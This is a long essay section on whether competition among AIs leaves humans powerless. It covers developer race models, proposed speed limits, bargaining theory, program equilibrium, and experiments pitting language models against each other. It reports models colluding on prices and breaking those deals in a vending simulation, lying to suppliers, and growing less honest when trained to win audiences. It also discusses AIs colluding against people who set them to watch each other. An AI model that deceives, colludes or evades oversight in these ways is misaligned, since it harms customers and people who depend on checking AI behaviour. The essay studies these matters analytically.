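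Suppose a government raises 80 of its 100 units of revenue by taxing people's earnings. A health programme that costs 5 units and makes people 10 per cent more productive brings in another 8, so even a selfish ruler would pay for it. If AI companies instead provide 80 units and people only 20, the same programme still costs 5 units but brings in only 2. Voters might insist on it anyway, but the ruler no longer has a financial reason to agree.

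People have often used one institution to correct another. In nineteenth-century Britain, campaigners and newspapers helped persuade Parliament to limit child labour in factories. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy, the state and culture could all weaken together, so that none could correct the others. Companies made rich by AI could lobby for favourable laws, and a government that depended on their taxes would be inclined to agree. AI-made media could then persuade the public that the change was good. A government that resisted might fall behind other countries. They therefore think that aligning each AI with its user would not be enough.

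Oil states are a partial test because their governments can live on income that requires few workers. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and collects no income tax from them, so a government that doesn't need people's taxes may still treat them generously. But about two-thirds of the population are foreigners, who receive much less, and in 2024 the ruler suspended parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives. However, both countries still need human workers, soldiers and officials, which a fully automated state would not.

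*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. The assumption needs defending because AI companies rely on customers, investors, power grids and chip factories, and mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt all of these while machines still depended on them. Such a crisis might also give people a reason to act. But it might only delay their loss of power, and a government that feared unrest could use AI to suppress it.

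It is also unclear how quickly people would lose influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads through the economy, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. Since no single AI or event causes the disaster, much of the prevention would consist of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people still have what they need. The flowchart puts the events in order but doesn't show how quickly they would happen, which largely determines whether a legislature could respond.

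### The race among developers

Limits are easiest to set before AIs run the economy, but rivalry among the companies and states that develop AI may use up this time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

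c − s

wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 unit if its own AI works, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures how hostile the teams are.

Suppose e is 1, so each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It takes the risk because this gives it almost a 20 per cent chance of success, and losing would give it nothing it values. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.3, because the second team then can't win without abandoning all precautions and making a disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

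A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to teams with the same hostility and a maximum capability of 2.

| What teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
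| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' can't tell when they are weak or when a rival is close behind, so they have less reason to take extra risks. If every team's capability is known, the leader can see when the race is close and cuts its precautions to stay in front. When teams are less hostile, sharing this information is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own capability, but neither is ever safer than knowing nothing.

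The model leaves out treaties, regulators and partial disasters, but it shows why a careful team may be unable to slow down alone, and why teams would gain from a rule that applied to all of them.

### Limits that companies have proposed

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the kind of information that can make such a race more dangerous. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.2 for the newer models.

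Pachocki accepted that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought a shared measure was more important. According to Mint's *Explained*, he wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Companies would need information about one another to check that everyone complied. If they publish that information but never agree on a limit, they could end up in the more dangerous kind of race.

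OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal includes no figures, penalties or enforcer, so it doesn't bind anyone, including OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

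Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, when the model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an example from his article. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but has a lower overall capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on text prediction would therefore have stopped the less capable model first.

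Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to worsen the measured score without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AIs that depart from what people intend. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would make a limit harder to evade, but his response doesn't commit Anthropic to a limit either.

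Anthropic has placed some limits on itself. It postponed the first stage of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, although UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research how to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either limit, since only Anthropic knew the original start date and it decides which work the 14-day rule covers.

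Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that voluntary measures are not enough and wants Congress to pass a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, which include independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He rejects a complete pause. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Unlike the voluntary promises, either law would bind companies, but as of early December Congress had passed neither.

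### What governments have agreed

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of September 29. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

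Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it.

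An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. In September both governments rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping as calling the idea a "Cold War playbook". The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China, in its own account, said that AI should always stay under human control. Voice of America reported in November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement after the talks included it. So neither country has accepted a specific limit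 that the other could check.

The United States might be able to slow down without China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed the release of new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on using AI for research would reduce the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates weaken the claim that any country that slows down must lose. But they apply to a leader whose followers copy it, and are less reassuring if the two sides are level.

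Governments have restrained a global industry before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set dates for cutting production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Every member of the United Nations eventually did. Agreement was easier because the industry had only a few large producers, and they could develop substitutes. AI is much more valuable to its makers than those chemicals were, and a slower model is a poor substitute for a faster one. But a handful of companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so governments could enforce a limit by controlling who receives them, though only while people still controlled the chip factories.

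## Whether competing AIs could agree to stop, and whether humans would be included

Even if people lost the power to limit competition among AIs, the AIs might limit it themselves. Most of them would lose something in an endless contest, and they might be much better than governments at making agreements that hold. A binding agreement among them would make the argument's first premise false, but it would help people only if it left them enough to live on.

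### Why rational rivals fight

Wars destroy things that both sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational leaders ever fight them. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two parties who have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any split between $31 and $69. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of what is in dispute, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

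p − c_A and p + c_B

The two sides don't have to like each other or want the same things, and each may want the whole $100. Even a growth-maximising agent could make such a deal, as long as fighting would use up resources it could have used to grow. The result doesn't hold for a party that enjoys fighting or would rather gamble for everything than take a safe share. It also requires something the parties can divide, but when they can't, they can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

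Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties fight anyway. One is private information. If both sides are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. Talking may not help, because a weak side would also claim to be strong. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, for example, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army. They would not have believed Japan if it had simply said it was strong, and a detailed explanation of how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

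The other reason is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. This is the larger problem for competing AIs, because a bargain can change who is stronger.

### When the winner can come back for more

Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Suppose they are disputing 100 units of territory and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, whoever won. The first country can expect 50 units from a war and the second 30, so both would gain from a peaceful split of 60 to 40.

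But the extra territory might raise the first country's chance of winning the next war to 80 per cent. The second could then expect only 10 units from fighting, so the first could demand 90. If the second country expects this, it will fight now for an average of 30 units instead of accepting 40 and ending with 10. The war leaves the first country worse off too, because it gets 50 units on average when it would have been content with 60.

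Fearon suggests that this happened in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

The same problem arises without any transfer of territory if one side is growing faster. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. The problem could be extreme among AIs, since one that redesigned itself faster than its rival might go from equality to dominance within a year or two. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's theory to the race to develop AI and argues that both of his causes of war, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

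A large advantage from striking first can also make peace impossible to sustain. If whichever side attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, and each side still loses 10 units in a war, each can expect 60 units from a surprise attack. No division of the 100 available units gives both sides that much, so at least one would expect to do better by attacking.

### What AIs could do that states cannot

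Better technology might overcome some of these obstacles. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The United States would struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing information that would help an attacker. But AIs might be able to prove something similar about themselves while keeping the details secret.

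To secure promises, he considers escrow, which Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. The first country in his example gains 30 units by coming back for more. It would have no reason to come back if it had deposited something worth over 30 with a third party and would lose the deposit by doing so. But under full competition, no authority is available to hold the deposit. Cryptographic escrow services, used mostly by criminals, can already hold digital money without a bank, but software cannot hold land or factories in the same way.

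Rivals might also build a "treaty bot", a robot that enforces their agreement on its own. Each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly let fakes pass. A country could then get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead.

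Assadi notes that the trick might have failed in a programming language designed for mathematical proofs about what a program does. Such proofs are becoming much easier to produce. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote most of about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics in two months. But a proof can still establish the wrong thing if one side has misunderstood what the agreed wording allows.

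### Programs that read each other

Code can help enforce a treaty, but it can also make cooperation possible without an enforcer. If two parties can read each other's code before acting, they can sometimes cooperate even in a single encounter.

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation among AIs, explains the idea in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can either take $1 or give the other $3, so both take the $1, though each would have received $3 if both had given. In a modified version, each player submits a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other before it decides.

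The simplest program that works gives the $3 if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise takes the $1. If both players submit it, both get $3. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that takes the $1, and could get at most $1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is stable. Moshe Tennenholtz gave such pairs the name "program equilibrium" in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee.

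A single extra space in one program makes both programs take the money. Two AIs built by different companies would have no chance of matching exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a program called FairBot that doesn't need an exact match. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it doesn't.

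Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided they search far enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch reports that he got this puzzle wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try it without hints. The explanation is Löb's theorem: if a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Their code is enough to prove this, so by the theorem the statement has a proof, and each program finds it.

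Bárász, Christiano and colleagues had already shown this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) for idealised programs with no limit on proof length. Critch's version covers programs with limited resources, and the two programs need not have the same code.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the proof with a simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, this can create a chain of simulations within simulations. The chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and every program above it copies that choice.

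| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an extra space | Against a program that always takes the $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with its exact copy | Both get $3 | Both get $1 | Both get $1 |
| FairBot, with a long enough search | Both get $3 | Both get $3 | Both get $1 |
| Oesterheld's, with a 5 per cent chance | Both get $3 | Both get $3 | It averages $0.95, the other $1.15 |

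With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the number nearly doubles at each step. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, conclude that the original method does not work well for more than two players, and a world of competing AIs would contain many more.

Being able to read each other's code also doesn't determine which bargain the parties reach. Tennenholtz proved that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable in such games, including unequal ones, and it is still stable for both programs to always take the $1.

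### How much AIs could see of one another

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". On this view, humans could not expect to benefit from playing AIs off against each other, and full competition among superintelligences would not last long. Others add that such AIs could show one another their code and edit themselves to make their promises binding.

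Assadi is not convinced. Today's AI systems are neural networks, made up of billions of numbers adjusted by training. If future systems are much larger versions of these, they may understand their own code no better than we understand our own brains. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. Assadi allows that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but he thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

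But partial knowledge may be enough. Duclaux and colleagues took eight simple programs, including one like FairBot, and varied how much each could learn about which of the eight it was facing. Each program also had a caution level, which was how confident it had to be about its opponent before cooperating. With caution at 80 per cent, no program cooperated in any stable outcome when the programs' information removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty, but full cooperation became stable when it removed 48 per cent. When the researchers let successful programs multiply, every population they simulated above the threshold ended up cooperating fully. Programs that had to be certain before cooperating needed full information about which program they were facing.

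Selection can therefore favour cooperation when agents know enough about one another. But these programs could rely on their opponent being one of eight, whereas an AI might face a rival unlike anything it had seen. It would also need to know that the code it had read was the code its rival was running. And if it let a rival run copies of it, the rival could use them to search for ways to fool it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that language models writing programs for such games came up with both deceptive and cooperative strategies.

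Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible for AIs that can redesign themselves to be readable and have time to do so. It is much weaker for the first generations of competing AIs, which may resemble present systems and are the most likely to include some that care about people.

### Merging, and an AI that enforces the treaty

AIs could merge so that no separate winner remained to come back for more. In Assadi's example, the two sides might build a successor that gave 60 per cent of the weight to the first side's goals and 40 per cent to the second's, then hand everything over to it. The danger would come while they were building the successor, when each side has a reason to tilt it toward its own goals.

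Millidge thinks merging could snowball until a singleton forms. Large empires have broken up partly because their rulers had to rely on generals and officials with their own ambitions, whereas an AI could use copies of itself instead. He expects a merged mind to have broader goals than a singleton that one company built by mistake, because nobody would join a mind that ignored what they wanted. Its parts might still copy themselves at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do, so it would need ways to stop them.

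"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows how much depends on who designs the enforcer. It has two endings, and in both an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to keep the peace between their countries. In one ending, only the American AI is loyal to people. The Chinese AI settles for a modest share of outer space, both countries gradually replace their computer chips with ones that run only Consensus-1, and humanity flourishes. In the other ending, neither AI cares about people. The two governments believe Consensus-1 will protect them, but it serves the goals of the AIs that built it and later kills nearly everyone.

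The treaty stops the rivalry in both of the scenario's endings, but people survive in only one. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about what AIs would do.

### The race to commit first

The power to bind oneself can also cause a fight. In Fearon's example, one party irreversibly commits to go to war unless it gets $69 of $100. The other can expect only $30 from a war, so it does best to accept the remaining $31. Each party would therefore like to commit first. If both commit before learning that the other has, they have to fight, although both would have preferred almost any compromise.

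Kokotajlo described this as the "commitment races problem" in 2019. He worried that agents would rush to commit before thinking carefully, and that some of their commitments would be disastrous. Greater intelligence does not obviously help. An AI might even avoid finding out what its rival has committed to, because a threat works only on someone who knows about it.

AIs could reduce the danger by committing to a rule instead of an amount, such as "I will accept an equal split from anyone who accepts the same". But they might disagree about what is fair. One might want to divide the solar system equally among AIs, and another might want shares in proportion to power.

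People could die in such a fight without taking part in it, especially if one side had committed itself to a threat against the Earth.

### Who would be at the table

In *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, Thane Ruthenis argues that AIs that distrust one another might still cooperate against people. Ruthenis is replying to the suggestion that people could stay in control by setting hostile AIs to watch each other.

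Ruthenis accepts that AIs might cooperate by reading each other's code, or even without communicating, because good reasoners would reach the same conclusions and could predict one another. But he thinks a more ordinary explanation is enough. Powerful parties talk to one another faster and more often than to the weak, so they have more chances to adjust a deal in their own favour. For example, oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, and rival colonisers still divide up the same land.

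He imagines a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other, and a clever member of the tribe offers to guide one of them to valuable resources in return for protection. That nation considers the offer, which is reasonable. But it meets with its enemy far more often than with the tribe, to discuss trade and other territories as well as this one, and it hints at the tribe's offer as a bargaining tool. The enemy soon learns enough to make a better offer, and the two nations divide the land.

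If AIs agreed to build a joint successor, humans would have the further handicap of being unable to check whether it shared their values, so they couldn't safely join the agreement. An AI could teach them how to check, but it would have a reason not to, because each additional party would leave less for the others. Nate Soares of MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from decision theory. He argues that AIs good at cooperating do so with agents whose choices verifiably depend on theirs. In his view, people can't read an AI well enough to make their choices depend on its choices, so the AIs would divide the world without them.

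History partly supports Ruthenis. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. But in 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave the central part of Siam, now Thailand, independent, because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Siam was not a party to that agreement either and lost much outlying land to both empires, but it survived. AIs might similarly leave the Earth alone if each feared what a rival would do with it.

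A more direct objection is that Ruthenis assumes no AI cares about people for their own sake. One reply to the post argues that partly aligned AIs would form a natural coalition because their different goals overlap on humanity, and that misaligned AIs might form another to oppose it. Arnold grants that some early AIs are somewhat nice, so Ruthenis's case would need changes to apply to Arnold's argument, unless competition has already removed those AIs.

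### What people could bargain with

Self-interest, as well as kindness, could lead AIs to keep the peace with humans. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* uses Fearon's theory to argue that AIs would sooner compromise with humans than fight them, since war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade does. Models of war don't generally predict war just because two sides want different things.

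By Fearon's formula, people could obtain at most their chance of winning plus what the AIs would lose from the fighting itself. The table gives invented figures for three stages, as percentages of everything the two sides could divide.

| Stage | People's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to the AIs | Most that people could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People run the power grids and chip factories | 50% | 30% | 80% |
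| AIs run most industry on Earth | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| AIs have moved their industry into space | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Even at the last stage, people could in principle get something just by being a nuisance to fight. If the Sun's whole output were at stake, 0.01 per cent of it would be more than 200,000 times the sunlight AIs would give up by leaving a moving gap for the Earth.

The commenter's argument, however, assumes that both sides can negotiate successfully, and people would be the side losing power. AIs at the second stage could promise people 15 per cent, then offer 0.01 per cent after moving to space. People would know this in advance, as the weaker country does in Assadi's example, so they might try to shut the AIs down while they still could. The AIs would then have a reason to strike first. Under the formula, people also get nothing if the AIs would lose nothing by killing them.

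Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. AIs could do the same by leaving chip factories or the power grid under human control, or by accepting a design that friendly AIs had checked on people's behalf. People are in the best position to insist on such concessions now, before they need the agreement.

AIs that care about people could also buy protection for them. If sparing the Earth costs the other AIs 1 unit of resources, and the AIs that care would pay up to 100, both groups gain at any price in between. Once industry is in space, even an AI with a millionth of all resources could afford this. The others might charge far more than their cost, since they would know how much the buyer cared. They could also threaten the Earth again after being paid, so the deal would have to bind them permanently.

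Including humans in an agreement may take few resources, but as Yudkowsky illustrated with his comparison to a billionaire's fortune, that alone gives AIs that are indifferent to humans no reason to include them. Weaker AIs might support a general rule that the strong must spare the weak, because it would protect them too, but they could just as easily support a rule that protected weaker AIs and excluded humans.

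### Whether a deal would end the competition

An agreement ends full competition only if it protects its members from the consequences of being less competitive. Many treaties would provide less protection than that, and some would protect only AIs.

| What the AIs agree | Competition that continues | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Not to fight | Growth, trade and bidding for resources | Other AIs may outbid their protectors for land and energy |
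| To fix each AI's territory for good | None over territory | It depends on who holds the Earth |
| To merge | None, if the merger holds | It depends on the merged goals |
| To reserve the Earth for people | Everything elsewhere | They live as long as someone enforces the agreement |

A ban on war might do little to protect people if the AIs could still buy and sell everything people need. In the bidding model described earlier, an AI that gave 1 per cent of its income to humans lost nearly everything in about 700 rounds without any violence.

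A deal can also end the competition and still kill everyone. If the dominant actors were AIs that agreed to cover the Earth with factories, people would die. No human would have chosen this outcome, but it would not be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, so the argument about competition would fail at its first premise.

### How late is too late

Arnold's condition was that AIs must agree while those that care about people can still impose the agreement. This is stricter than necessary if AIs can bargain, because a minority that cannot impose an agreement might still be able to trade for one planet.

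Reserving the Earth for people would take a smaller share of all resources over time, though. A minority with 5 per cent of all resources could not do it while most industry was still on Earth. Once industry had moved into space, the minority could do it using almost none of its resources, provided the people were still alive. A late agreement is therefore useful only if something has already protected people through the years when protecting them took the most resources.

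AIs also have more reason to agree early, before they know which of them will fall behind, because a rule that protects the weak insures each of them against becoming weak. Later, the leaders know who they are and have less to gain from such a rule. If by then no AI with anything to trade still wants people to live, none will give up even a little to keep the Earth for them.

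## What present AI systems do when they compete

Researchers can make present AI systems compete in simulated markets, fisheries and wars, though they cannot yet observe superintelligent AIs bargaining over the solar system. Most of these present systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary language.

### Training models to win an audience

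The argument's third premise is that sparing people puts an AI at a disadvantage against its competitors. Honesty is a similar disadvantage if lies win customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how learning from winning affects a model's honesty.

El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning version. In a variant of the method, the writing model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought.

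A further model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misconduct. The table shows how often it found any before and after training with the variant.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
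| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78.

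These results show that training a model to win can make it less honest even if nobody wants that. They are much weaker evidence that honest models lose. After training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version 55.9 per cent of the time, 5.9 points better than even, while its rate of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, these pitches would explain about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's misleading pitches became 40 per cent more common, yet it won only 50.5 per cent of its contests. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

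El and Zou showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain was not limited to the simulated audience. But this kind of competition still rewards models for pleasing people, whereas under full competition an AI might sell only to other AIs.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-model version, in which a model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

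In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. TechFeed reports that they knew their rivals were AIs but not which models, because each went by a human name. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

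Suppose 300 customers a week always buy from the cheapest machine, or divide evenly if prices are equal. If everyone keeps the agreement, each seller makes $65 a week. A seller who charges a cent less gets all 300 customers and makes $192 that week, while the others make nothing. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, nobody makes a profit after that. Keeping the agreement for three weeks would earn a seller $195, more than it would make from one week of undercutting, so a patient seller has reason to keep the agreement in a simulation that lasts a year. It has less reason if its rivals are slow to notice or respond.

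Sol finished first with about $7,400, compared with $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. A $400 lead in one round is too small to show that breaking the agreement was profitable.

This episode supports the argument's first premise, that nothing limits the competition, because the model that proposed an agreement by email did not keep it. But the agreement would have raised prices for human customers, so they benefited when it failed. AIs that learned to keep such agreements would not necessarily treat people any better.

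In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing programs built on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being told to collude.

Other rounds cast doubt on the idea that misconduct wins. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena early in 2026, and a later model, Claude Fable 5, did so in most of its runs. Yet Fable 5 performed worse than expected, according to Distill Intelligence. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7. According to Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, it used honest tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) repeats his account. If his account is accurate, a model that paid the cost of treating customers fairly still won, contrary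 to the third premise.

Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* notes that models behave worse when they compete in the Arena than when they run a machine alone. This suggests that competition leads to misconduct, whether or not it is profitable. The models also knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated lying as part of a game, as a poker player does.

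### A shared fishery

A price agreement benefits sellers at their customers' expense, but in a simulation called GovSim, the agents need an agreement to save a resource they all depend on. In its fishing scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake has 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, less than the 60 tonnes they want.

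In the simulation described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five copies of the same model, given identical instructions, alternate between harvesting a shared resource and discussion for 12 simulated months. In the original experiments, reported in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), all but the most powerful models used up the resource, and even the best model sustained it for the full period in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22 per cent.

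The failures came partly from poor foresight. When the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, the resource lasted four months longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites later work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences also managed resources better. If poor foresight is the problem, more capable AIs should find it easier to limit their own competition, which counts against the first premise.

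The newest version, described in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), lets five agents running a fishery propose and vote on their own rules. These can fine anyone who catches too much, move resources between members or expel someone, and the simulation carries out whatever the agents adopt. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When fish were so scarce that the catch could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared.

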